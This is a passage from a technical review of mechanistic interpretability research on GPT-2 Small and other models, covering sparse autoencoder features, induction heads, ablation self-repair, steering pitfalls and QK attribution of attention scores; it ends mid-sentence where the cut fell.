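### Similar texts that leave a feature inactive

Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. These texts show what the feature responds to, but not which similar texts leave it inactive or which tokens turn it off. Kissane and colleagues examined the "board" feature much more thoroughly, but most features are never studied that closely.

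*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested whether features activate on new texts similar to those that already activate them. For each feature, a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) received 15 texts that activate it and wrote 10 similar ones, and the researchers counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They used a dictionary of about a million features on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on an automatic test of interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. These failures were not explained by poor imitation of the original texts. People who compared 62 of the texts that failed to activate the feature with the originals, without knowing which were which, rated 79% of them indistinguishable, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

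A clear label doesn't guarantee that a feature catches most cases of what it describes, although about 94% of the clearly labelled features caught more than half. The method is poorly suited to induction features because it shortens each text to the active token and 10 tokens on either side, then drops any feature that is inactive on more than a tenth of these snippets. An induction feature often copies from further back than 10 tokens, so shortening the text would remove the earlier copy that activates it. It is better to test these features on texts built by repeating sequences, so that the experimenter knows where the earlier copy is.

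### Rules that turn a feature off

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, address the second problem by working out a feature's conditions from the model's weights. They start with two dictionaries, one for the residual stream that a head reads and one for the head's output. For an output feature with encoder weights $\mathbf{w}$, each input feature $k$ has a value score, which measures how much the output feature's activation rises when the head attends to a position where $k$ is active:

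$$V_k = \mathbf{d}_k^\top W_V^\top \mathbf{w}.$$

Each pair of input features also has an attention score, which measures how strongly a position with feature $q$ attends to an earlier position with feature $k$:

$$S_{qk} = \mathbf{d}_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, \mathbf{d}_k.$$

These scores produce three kinds of rule. A skip-gram rule has the form "k … q activates the feature" and holds when $q$ attends to $k$ and $k$ has a positive value score. One feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, for example, is active on "then" if "If" came earlier. In an absence rule, $q$ attends more to another feature $k'$ than to $k$, but $k'$ has a negative value score, so "k … q" activates the output feature only if $k'$ is absent. A counting rule depends on how often something appears. For example, one first-layer feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

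The clearest absence rule involves a feature in head 0.0 that is normally active on the "com" at the end of a web address, because "com" attends to the earlier "://". The feature is active on an address at cnbc.com but inactive on one at twitter.com. The attention score between "com" and "twitter" is 0.097, compared with 0.079 for "://". The value score is −0.007 for "twitter" and 0.119 for "://". So "twitter" lowers the feature's activation very little directly, and turns it off mainly by drawing attention away from "://". Someone who read only the top-activating texts would see many web addresses but no sign of this exception.

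To extract such rules automatically, Friedman and colleagues trained a separate 2,048-feature SAE on the output of every head in GPT-2 Small. For every output feature, they took the 100 input features with the highest value scores, and for each of those, the 100 features that attend to it most. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs and tested whether the best ones could predict when the output feature is active. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, though the rules worked less well in later layers.

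This test is fairly easy to pass. The positive examples are the texts with the highest activations, and the negative examples are random texts on which the feature is inactive. Few random texts come close to matching a rule, so an overly broad rule will rarely fail. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The paper's estimates of how common absence rules are range from over a fourth of first-layer features to a majority of skip-gram features overall. These figures come from a rough check of the weights that considers only the top-scoring pair for each feature. On real text, the distracting token is present in 5% to 25% of the examples that match the skip-gram rule, and the feature is less active on those examples on average. For first-layer features, the researchers also inserted one to four copies of the distracting token, and each extra copy lowered the activation further.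 This is better evidence than the weights alone.

### An absence rule for a copying feature

The same arithmetic applies to induction. Suppose a feature stands for "B is next by induction" and the current token is A. To use invented numbers, an induction head gives an attention score of 4 to any token that came right after an earlier A, and a score of 0 to each of ten other tokens. B contributes 4 times its attention weight to the feature, the other tokens contribute nothing, and the feature is active only if the total exceeds 2.

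| Earlier in the text | Attention on B | Contribution | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B once | 0.85 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| A B once, A C once | 0.46 | 1.8 | 0 |
| A B twice, A C once | 0.63 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| A B once, A C once with a score of 5 | 0.26 | 1.0 | 0 |

In the second row, A B has occurred earlier and A has come up again, but the feature is inactive because C takes half of the available attention. The feature therefore follows an absence rule. In the third row, a second A B reactivates the feature, so it also follows a counting rule. In the last row, C has a higher score, which a head might assign if the tokens before A also matched. The 68 missed cases for "board" look much like the second and last rows. A full label for such a feature would be "B is next by induction, unless the text gives stronger support to another token".

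The extraction method would probably not find this rule by itself. It assumes that the head copies the same input features that attract its attention. An induction head attends to B because B is marked as following A, and then copies B's identity, so attention and copying depend on different features. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that these features can differ, and leave rules that combine several layers, such as induction, to future work. For now, the most practical check is to add a competing A C to a text and see how the feature responds.

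### When removing a part does little

Ablation can also mislead in deeper models, because later parts of the model may make up for the removed part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using factual statements and a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. When they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the predicted token. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower that token's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Other researchers had suggested that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, might cause this, but this model was trained without it.

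The effect of removing a component can understate its importance, because other components may compensate. In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small should predict "Mary", and it relies heavily on three attention heads to copy the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raise their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68.

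Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by removing a component and comparing the actual change in the correct token's logit with the change predicted from the component's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair after removing single heads in several model families on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream by its size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains.

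Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. In their view, certain later components oppose an earlier one all the time, in proportion to its signal, and removing the earlier component simply releases this opposition. They varied the signal of a few key neurons in four models that judge statements true or false, on a scale $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer). The contribution of a later component then followed a straight line,

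$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where a negative $\gamma$ means that the component works against the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 Small's name-copying circuit, seven of the ten heads that they could test followed the law, all with negative slopes.

The name-copying results of Gong and colleagues fit this account fairly well. The backup heads contribute 0.57 before any heads are removed, and their contribution grows step by step as more main heads are removed. But Ahmad and colleagues studied the law mainly on one true-or-false task, and three of the ten name-copying heads didn't follow it.

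Their argument also affects the choice of ablation. Researchers replace an activation with zeros, its average, or its value on another text. Each replacement corresponds to a value of $\lambda$ that varies from text to text and that the researcher doesn't choose. Two studies that remove the same feature in different ways may therefore get different results even if neither made a mistake.

The "board" feature is largely safe from self-repair because it is in its model's last attention layer, followed only by one MLP layer and the final rescaling. An induction feature in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small has six more attention layers after it, so a small effect from removing it could mean that the feature is unimportant or that later heads have compensated. To tell these apart, one can hold the later layers at their original values and measure only the direct effect. One can also use the method of Gong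 and colleagues, which removes the main components and then looks for others whose removal now matters more. In GPT-2 Small's name-copying circuit, it ranked the known backup heads well above other heads, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. For induction the gain was smaller. In eight other models, the heads it selected completed the induction circuit better than random heads did, but they beat the model's next-ranked induction heads in only five.

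### Why extreme steering proves little

Steering a feature changes what comes after it, so it can't show what activates the feature. A researcher could multiply the "board" feature by a large factor and see the model predict "board", but the decoder weights already show that this direction raises the logit of "board". A feature that is active whenever "board" is likely, regardless of repetition, would give the same result.

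Multiplying a feature by a large factor can also give misleading results. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note that some published experiments use factors of up to 15. They show that several common interventions, including merely replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction, move activations outside the range that the model normally produces. Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others can activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use, and in their constructed examples, such a pathway sometimes produced exactly the behaviour that the experimenter expected. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response was linear only for $\lambda$ between 1 and −1 and levelled off beyond that, so an effect at 15 times the normal strength is a poor guide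 to the effect at normal strength.

Researchers who steer an activation can at least check how far they have moved it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma 3, the steered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. Natural activations at the same positions varied in length by a similar amount. This check rules out large distortions, but a small change in an unusual direction could still pass it.

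Setting a feature to zero may create a combination of feature values that rarely occurs in the model, even though most features are zero on most tokens. For example, the "board" feature is normally active when the current token is A and both A and "board" have appeared earlier.

### Tests that justify the label

Taken together, five tests would justify calling a feature an induction feature for B:

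1. On random tokens that repeat, the feature is active on A where B came after an earlier A. It is inactive in the first copy and at the other repeated tokens. If the feature stands for a kind of token, such as capital letters, B can be any member of that kind.
2. In natural sentences where B is easy to guess, the feature is inactive until an earlier A B is added to the text.
3. When the text also contains A C, the activation falls, and it recovers as A B becomes more frequent.
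4. Most of the activation comes from the earlier B, and it disappears when a researcher corrupts the information that A came before B, over many texts.
5. Removing the feature at its normal strength lowers the probability of B, both with the later layers free to respond and with those layers held fixed.

The "board" feature passes the first two tests, though the evidence for the second comes from a few sentences. It also passes the fourth, but the evidence that it depends on a previous-token head comes from a single text. Removing the feature hurts "board" predictions most, and no attention layers come after it that could hide the effect. The third test has not been done, and only the 68 misses suggest how it would turn out. There is much less evidence for the features in the automatic family, only the behavioural check and the ablation of head 1.6.

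## What do the features reveal about attention heads that head scores miss?

The "board" feature shows one thing that one head copies. To find out what a whole head does, Kissane and colleagues found the ten features with the highest attribution scores for each head in GPT-2 Small and looked for a pattern in the texts that activate them. They then tested some of their guesses by measuring attention, removing heads or swapping activations. None of these tests needs a dictionary, so a faulty dictionary could lead to a wrong guess but couldn't make it pass.

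### Long and short matches

Layer 5 of GPT-2 Small contains two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5. Olsson and colleagues had observed that models have many induction heads that look redundant, and nobody had a good explanation until the features of these two heads suggested one. The features of 5.1 were active mostly where at least two tokens in a row repeated an earlier passage, as in A B C … A B, where C comes next. Those of 5.5 usually needed only one repeated token. For example, each head has a feature that predicts a hyphen. In the text that most activates 5.1's feature, the last four tokens also came before the earlier hyphen, while in the corresponding text for 5.5 only the last token did. Kissane and colleagues call the behaviour of 5.1 long-prefix induction and that of 5.5 short-prefix induction.

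A longer match helps when the same token has been followed by different tokens earlier in the text. Suppose a text mentions "in New York", then "of New Jersey", and now reaches "of New". Matching "New" alone leaves York and Jersey as equally good candidates, while matching "of New" leaves only Jersey.

The usual induction score barely reflects this difference, because it is computed on a random sequence repeated in full. One token matches at the start of the second copy, two match at the next position, and so on. With a sequence of 1,000 tokens, the score averages over 999 positions, and 998 of them have a match of at least two tokens. A head that ignores one-token matches therefore loses almost none of its score.

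The researchers made random texts with repeated passages of different lengths and computed the induction score for each length. They also took natural texts with a long match and replaced the second-to-last matching token with a random one, so that only one token still matched. In addition, they measured how much each head directly raises the logit of the correct token, and which kind of match each head attends to in ordinary text.

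| Test | Head 5.1 | Head 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Induction score with a one-token match | under 0.3 | about 0.7 |
| Induction score with a longer match | over 0.7 | over 0.7 |
| Induction score after cutting a natural long match to one token | 0.05, down from 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Direct effect on the correct token as the match grows | rises sharply | roughly constant |
| Matches that the head attends to in ordinary text | mostly two tokens or more | mostly one token |

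The drop in head 5.1 is probably due to the shorter match rather than some other effect of a random token in the middle of a sentence. Head 5.5 still attended to the right place in the same altered texts.

Only head 5.1 specializes in long matches. It does little with short ones, while 5.5 handles both, so the two heads attend to the same place on long matches. A model might still benefit from having both, because a long match is a more reliable sign of repetition, and a head that acts only then can make the prediction more confident. The experiments don't test that explanation.

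The split between heads may not be general either. Earlier researchers found long-prefix induction in both induction heads of a two-layer model, and a separate project found no clear difference between GPT-2 Small's induction heads. The two-layer result also shows that researchers can find long-prefix induction without a dictionary. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers got the idea of varying the match length from the features, but their evidence came from head-level tests.

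### How many jobs does a head have?

Applying the same reading procedure to all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small gave an estimate that at least 90% are polysemantic. One annotator grouped each head's ten features by theme. In the early layers, the features mostly concern single tokens and pairs of tokens. The middle layers have more abstract features, including groups for phrases about reasoning or about time and distance. In the last layer, the features mostly return to grammar.

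For 14 heads, all ten features seemed related. For another 8, all but one or two seemed related. Four heads had features of exactly two kinds, and the other 118 had a wider mixture. The 90% figure for polysemantic heads includes every head except the first 14. It would fall to 85% if the 8 heads with only one or two seemingly unrelated features were treated as having a single job.

The ten top-ranked features for each head are weak evidence that any of the 14 heads has only one job. Most of the GPT-2 Small dictionaries have about 2,000 features per head, so ten features are roughly half a percent of a head's share, and other jobs could easily appear further down the list. Ranking by attribution score also favours features that belong mostly to one head, so it misses work that several heads do together.

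Kissane and colleagues consider the evidence that a head has several jobs stronger than the evidence that it has only one, since one unrelated feature among the top ten is enough to rule out a single job. They therefore call 90% a lower bound on the share of heads with more than one job. This argument depends on how broadly one defines a job. All ten top features of head 5.10 track the topic or setting of a text and promote words that suit it. The annotator marked the head as polysemantic because some of the settings were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues concede that one could also call it a general context head. By contrast, in the survey, copying by induction counts as one job, although a head such as 6.9 has more than a hundred induction features for different tokens.

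The survey recovered several heads whose roles were already known. All ten features of head 4.11 marked it as a previous-token head, and all ten of 6.9 were induction features. The annotator mostly didn't know beforehand which heads other researchers had studied, so these matches don't just reflect the annotator's expectations.

Some of the top features of head 10.2, a polysemantic head, copy a digit from earlier in the text, as when the 8 in "Image 2/8" recurs in "Image 5/8". Others predict the random-looking strings at the end of web addresses. To check the head's role without using the dictionary, the researchers wrote a set of artificial texts for each task, removed each head in layer 10 in turn and measured the change in loss. Removing 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks. This is good evidence that 10.2 takes part in both, but the test covers one head out of 130 and compares it only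 with others in the same layer. The results were messier when the researchers looked for the suspected behaviours of other heads in natural text.

Showing that a head has one main role takes much more work than reading its top features. *Copy Suppression* (2023) does so for head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, which lowers the probability of a token if earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. The paper explains 76.9% of the head's impact with this single role. Kissane and colleagues found layer 10 features that fit this account. The features belong mainly to 10.7 and lower the logits of tokens that occurred earlier. But reading a head's top features doesn't measure how much of its impact they explain.

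In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined the same question in Claude Haiku 3.5, a much larger model from Anthropic. One early-layer head attends from each line break to the previous one, which helps the model measure line length. It also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and joins the pieces of long words. When the researchers plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they vary most, the three behaviours formed separate clusters.

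Another head in the same model shows how reading a head's top features could suggest too many jobs. Earlier work at Anthropic had identified it as a head that picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question. But the texts on which it is most active include no such questions, and it uses entirely different features in other settings, such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence or writing dialogue. A reader of its top features would probably have called it polysemantic. However, the head's key weights map several of these features to similar directions, even though they are nearly unrelated in the residual stream, and in every case the head copies whatever the model has marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one job, though they aren't fully convinced.

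Two features with different labels may still belong to the same job, so the 90% estimate could be too high. It could also be too low, because ten features miss some jobs. The survey is most useful as a list of guesses about particular heads, and most of those guesses still need a test like the one for head 10.2.

### What the induction heads signal about names

The features also helped explain GPT-2 Small's name-copying circuit, which completes text such as "After John and Mary went shopping, John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". According to *Interpretability in the Wild*, induction heads and duplicate-token heads (which attend to an earlier copy of the current token) detect that the second "John" is a repeat. S-inhibition heads then move this information to the end of the text. There, it makes the name mover heads, which copy a name from earlier in the text, attend less to "John"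 and so more to "Mary".

The information consists of the repeated name's identity and a "positional signal" about where that name first appeared. The original study showed that the positional signal matters but did not determine what it encodes. It might have encoded the name's absolute position in the text, for example, or its distance from the second copy.

Kissane and colleagues looked for the answer in the output of layer 5 at the second "John". They wrote this output as the sum of its SAE features and the SAE's reconstruction error, which left the model's behaviour unchanged. Then they removed one feature at a time and measured how much the logit of "Mary" still exceeded that of "John". Hundreds of features were active at this position in at least one prompt, but only three lowered the gap by more than 0.2 on average when removed. Removing the reconstruction error made little difference.

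All three features are active on repeated tokens and depend on the word "and". Two matter when the sentence begins "John and Mary", and they seem to mean that the repeated token first appeared before "and". The third matters when the sentence begins "Mary and John", and seems to mean that the token first appeared after "and". All three belong mainly to head 5.5. Its attention pattern would suggest ordinary induction in both cases, so attention alone would not show that the head writes different information in each.

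This suggested that the positional signal depends only on which side of "and" the name was on. To test this without the dictionary, the researchers replaced the outputs of the two induction layers, 5 and 6, at the second "John" with the outputs from an altered sentence. The altered sentence had different names, extra filler at the start and more filler between the two copies of the repeated name, but it kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". On a scale where 100% is the normal gap between the two names and 0% is the gap after zeroing those outputs, the gap after the replacement was 93%. For example, if the normal gap were 4 and zeroing reduced it to 1, the gap after the replacement would be about 3.8.

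This result alone can't separate the "and" hypothesis from a simpler one. In these sentences, the name before "and" is also the first of the two names, so the signal might only distinguish the first name from the second. The researchers therefore left everything else unchanged and replaced "and" with "alongside". The model kept only 43%, even though the names and their positions were the same. Other replacements gave a range of results:

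| Word that replaces "and" | Share of the effect preserved |
|---|---|
| plus | 68% |
| with | 47% |
| alongside | 43% |
| comma | 35% |
| besides | 33% |
| including | 29% |

These results show that "and" matters a great deal, but not that it is the only thing that matters. If the signal depended only on that exact word, every replacement should do about the same damage. But "plus", which can join two names in much the same way, preserves more than twice as much of the signal as "including". The features may respond more generally to one name being joined to another, or the layers may also carry some information about order. The feature labels are compatible with the first explanation, since a related feature in layer 3 responds to "or" as well as "and".

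*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, still uses the older description, in which the positional signal is whether the repeated name came first or second. Both descriptions make the same predictions on the standard sentences, because the first name always comes before "and" and the second always comes after it. Distinguishing them requires sentences with a different connecting word.

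The features also changed the account of S-inhibition head 8.6. Kissane and colleagues followed the layer 5 features through this head to the queries of name mover head 9.9, and measured how they affect 9.9's attention to the second of the two names. In "Mary and John … John", the features lower that attention, which is the inhibition that gives head 8.6 its label. In "John and Mary … John", they raise it, so head 8.6 also directs attention towards the right answer. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in these attention scores across 100 prompts.

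Here the dictionary contributed more than it did for heads 5.1 and 5.5. Researchers had already studied this circuit closely, head by head, without noticing the role of "and". Ge, Zhu and colleagues also found features related to "and" in this task with their own dictionaries, so the finding is less likely to be an accident of one dictionary. But the causal evidence comes from the altered sentences, which don't involve features.

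The SAEs were also good enough to study the induction heads' signal, but not the whole path from the names to the answer. Using SAE reconstructions in any one of layers 1 to 6 left the model's performance on the task nearly unchanged. In layers 0, 7 and 8 they clearly reduced it, and in the last three layers they increased the gap between the names while distorting the model's predictions overall. The researchers suspect the later layers need many rare features, such as one for each name, which are harder for an SAE to learn.

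### Why models have so many induction heads

Differences like those between 5.1 and 5.5 are one possible answer to the question of redundancy. Luger and colleagues found another kind of difference in Claude Haiku 3.5, where early induction heads mostly copy literally and those in the middle layers match more loosely. One middle-layer head helps with rhyme. At the end of a line that finishes with "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. Other heads match a word with its translation, or "aunt" with "uncle". The induction score underrates these heads because it counts only matches between identical tokens.

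Specialisation is only part of the explanation, because the number of induction heads also depends on how a model learns to copy. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) added a dedicated copying head to the end of the network. At each step, this head assigns a probability to every earlier position, and the model mixes the tokens at those positions into its ordinary prediction. The model learns when to rely on the head. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with and without it, using the same data and settings, and then counted the attention heads with an induction score above 0.3 on a random sequence that occurs twice.

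When the two copies together were 128 tokens long, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 induction heads out of 768 attention heads. The models with a copying head had 4, and usually did most of their induction with one of them. They also copied better. Those with full attention predicted the second copy almost perfectly at every length, while the ordinary models got worse as the copies grew longer. At 2,048 tokens, the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8 nats on the second copy, worse than a random guess.

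A model can therefore copy very well with few induction heads if it has another copying mechanism. Godey and Artzi argue that copying is hard for ordinary models to learn because the output layer passes back only a small part of the training signal to earlier layers. The copying head provides a second route for that signal. In a smaller model, they let the copying head make predictions but blocked its training signal from reaching the rest of the network, and only about a quarter of the improvement in loss remained. This supports their explanation of the better loss. They didn't count induction heads in that experiment, so it's plausible but untested that the same explanation accounts for the head counts.

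Changing the training loss has a similar effect. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) compares an ordinary model with variants whose training ignores the loss on tokens that copying could predict. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads had a prefix-matching score above 80%, while only one did in the variants. Six of the ten heads that matched prefixes best in the variants didn't copy and instead lowered the probability of the correct token, compared with two in the ordinary model.

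Some of the redundancy may also be real, in that one head can take over from another. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads to the training examples that promote them, and compares the induction scores of all heads across its experiments. In the smallest Pythia model (14 million parameters), the scores changed by at most about 0.1 and mostly in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads became much weaker while others became stronger. A head that looks unnecessary in a finished model might have done more if training had gone differently.

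These counts don't show which kinds of induction head a model loses when such heads are less necessary. Godey and Artzi's test repeats a whole random sequence, so nearly every position has a long match, and the test would count heads like 5.1 and 5.5 alike. It would miss most heads that match by rhyme or translation. Scoring the same models separately on one-token and longer matches would show whether the copying head replaces both kinds, and reading the features of the four remaining heads might show what they still do.

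## How does the model find the right earlier place to copy from?

Heads 5.1 and 5.5 of GPT-2 Small copy in much the same way but differ mainly in which earlier positions they attend to. Researchers found that difference using features of an attention layer's output, but those features can't explain it. An attention-output SAE takes the heads' weighted sums as input, and these already include the attention weights. If two heads with the same OV circuit attended equally to the same "board" for unrelated reasons, the SAE would receive the same input from both. Direct feature attribution also takes the attention weights as given. Explaining the weights requires features for the QK circuit.

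### What frozen attention leaves out

This gap became more obvious once researchers began tracing whole computations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs from that layer onwards. The paper then built an attribution graph for each prompt, with active features as nodes and edges giving the amount that one feature adds to another's activation. These amounts add up only if everything between two features is linear. Attention isn't linear, so the researchers held the attention weights fixed at the values recorded on the prompt. The edges therefore measure what the OV circuits carry, and the graph doesn't show how the QK circuits determined which position to attend to.

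Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude Haiku 3.5 completes with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features on the first "Sally" to "say Sally" features at the end and to the output. The graph is correct but explains very little, because "visiting" and "sad" also occurred earlier and the model didn't copy them. Ameisen and colleagues concede that earlier work without a dictionary, on two-layer models, explained more by showing that the head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it.

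Researchers still commonly freeze attention in this way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses an open-source version of the same method. Freezing attention is harmless for many questions, but for repeated text, most of what needs explaining is how the model chooses the position to copy from.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Before the softmax, the score between the current position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is a product of the two residual streams with a fixed matrix in between:

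$$s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j.$$

Suppose a researcher has an SAE for the residual stream that the head reads. The SAE writes the stream at each position as a bias $\mathbf{b}$, plus the active features, plus an error $\mathbf{e}$ that it failed to rebuild:

$$x_i = \mathbf{b} + \sum_q f_q(i)\,\mathbf{d}_q + \mathbf{e}_i.$$

Substituting this for both streams and multiplying out gives

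$$s_{ij} = \sum_q \sum_k f_q(i)\, f_k(j)\, S_{qk} + (\text{terms with a bias or an error}), \qquad S_{qk} = \mathbf{d}_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, \mathbf{d}_k.$$

In this expansion, called QK attribution, each term in the double sum belongs to one feature at the query position and one at the key position. $S_{qk}$, the attention score that Friedman and colleagues used to extract their rules, depends only on the weights of the model and the dictionary. Multiplying it by the two features' activations gives the pair's contribution on a particular text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the full expansion, including the bias terms and a division by the square root of the head's dimension that the formula here omits. Most models also normalise the stream before it enters the head, so the terms add up exactly only if the normalisation is held at its value for that text.

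In the text A B C D A, the query is at the second A and the key is at B. To use invented numbers, the feature "current token is A" has an activation of 2 at the query, and "previous token was A" has an activation of 3 at the key. If the weight between these two features is 0.9, the pair contributes 2 × 3 × 0.9 = 5.4 to the attention score.

| Query at the second A | "previous token was A" | "current token is B" | Bias |
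|---|---|---|---|
| "current token is A" | 5.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "inside a list" | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Bias | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

The nine entries add up to a score of 7.3, most of which comes from one pair. A real table would also have a row and a column for the errors.

Attention depends on how this score compares with the scores of other positions. At D, the first key feature would be "previous token was C". Suppose its pair with "current token is A" contributes −0.6 and every other entry stays the same. The score at D is then 1.3, which is 6.0 lower than at B, so the softmax gives B about $e^6 \approx 400$ times as much weight. The bias column adds 1.0 to both scores, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The bias row can affect it, because its entries depend on the key. A large entry there means the head favours certain positions whatever the current token is. Ge and colleagues found this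 in head 1.1 of GPT-2 Small, which attends to square brackets.

### Training on the queries and keys

Farrell trained SAEs directly on attention heads' query and key vectors in *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, a two-week project on GPT-2 Small and a two-layer attention-only model. In the two-layer model's induction head, the query features generally meant "I am X" and the key features "I follow X", where X was either one common token or a group of related ones, such as "city", "island", "state" and "county". These are the two sides of the match in the two-head circuit, and the SAEs learned them without labels.

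Farrell tested them on the text "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D". The model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so induction predicts "urs" after the final "D".

| Features used to rebuild the key at the first "urs" | Probability of "urs" |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.89 |
| All active features | 0.88 |
| All except "I follow D" | 0.008 |
| Only "I follow D" | 0.78 |

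About a hundred features were active on a typical token, but a single one accounted for nearly all of the prediction, so a high L0 is not always an obstacle to interpretation. Farrell also put "D" into a sequence of 50 random tokens that occurs twice, and removed the "I follow D" feature from the keys of the first copy. Induction got much worse at "D" than at the other tokens, so the feature's effect is specific. It is less clear whether the feature is enough by itself. When Farrell removed the other features from that key in the random text, the "I follow D" feature had to be five times its normal strength to restore a high probability.

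Only 215 of the 8,192 key features were ever active, far fewer than the number of tokens in the vocabulary, but the head still performed induction on random tokens only slightly worse than before. Farrell attributes this to most features responding to several related tokens, with combinations of features providing enough detail to tell tokens apart. The test is also fairly easy, because the head only has to distinguish one token from 49 others, not from the whole vocabulary.

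In the earlier step of the circuit, by contrast, nearly every feature in the two-layer model's previous-token head was tied to one position in the text, whatever the token. The query feature for position 40, for example, matched best with the key feature for position 39. This head finds the previous token by its position, and the induction head then finds the right mark by its content.

The method worked much less well on GPT-2 Small. In the Dursley text, head 5.1 put 0.63 of its attention on "urs", but only 0.13 when Farrell used the SAE reconstructions. For this model's heads, often about 85% of the features were dead. The query SAE for head 5.1 nonetheless recovered 97.6% of the loss, so a good average over ordinary text does not rule out a large failure in the behaviour under study. The key SAE may have been the weaker of the two, because Farrell generally found keys harder to train on.

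Training on queries and keys separately also doesn't show which query features go with which key features. *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary*, a project from the winter of 2023–24, addressed this by training the two dictionaries together to reproduce the attention pattern. The authors argue that most variation in queries and keys only changes scores that are too low to matter after the softmax, so reconstructing all of it wastes features. They used 2,400 query features and 2,400 key features in each of three layers of GPT-2 Small, which allows about 69 million combinations of query feature, key feature and head per layer. They then trained a mask to remove the combinations not needed to reproduce the pattern, leaving only 25,000 to 51,000.

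If 100 features are active at each position, a single attention score has 10,000 feature pairs, and Ameisen and colleagues feared that so many pairs would make QK attribution impractical. In GPT-2 Small, at least, very few pairs affect attention. Those pairs weren't always easy to interpret, though, and 80% to 95% of the features died in training. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) and *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) present methods that look for this kind of structure without training a dictionary.

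### "WebM", step by step

Ge and colleagues used QK attribution to complete their account of the "WebM" example. Their feature for single capital letters is active on the second "Web", and head 5.1 supplies it with the identity of the first "M". To find out why the head attends to that "M", they split its attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Each of the top pairs had a "Web" feature at the query and a "previous token is Web" feature at the key.

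They then traced the "previous token is Web" features further back and found that these came mainly through head 2.2, a previous-token head. Head 2.2 attends to the preceding token because of a group of first-layer features that collect information about position. This lets it mark "M" as following "Web". Head 5.1 then matches that mark with the current "Web" and copies "M". In this model, which was trained on ordinary text, every step of the two-head circuit appears as an interaction between features.

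The trace doesn't explain everything that head 5.1 is known to do. Kissane and colleagues found that this head mostly ignores matches of a single token. In the sentence that Ge and colleagues used, the word "in" comes before both copies of "Web", so the match is longer than one token, but the top pairs involve only "Web". The preference for longer matches might come from pairs further down the list, or from the "previous token is Web" features being more active after some phrases than others. The trace also covers only one sentence, which the researchers wrote for the purpose, and they caution that their circuits may not generalise to other inputs.

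### "Aunt Sally" in a larger model

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added QK attribution to the attribution graphs for Claude Haiku 3.5. A large model has many heads, so they first had to find which ones carried a given edge. This is impractical with cross-layer transcoders, because two features can be many layers apart and the number of possible routes through the heads grows exponentially with the distance. They therefore trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge passes through more than one head in a row. Multitoken transcoders would also solve this problem, but they left larger errors. The drawback of using SAEs is that the graph no longer treats MLP layers linearly, and its account of them may hold only for the prompt studied.

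The contribution of head $h$ to an edge is its head loading:

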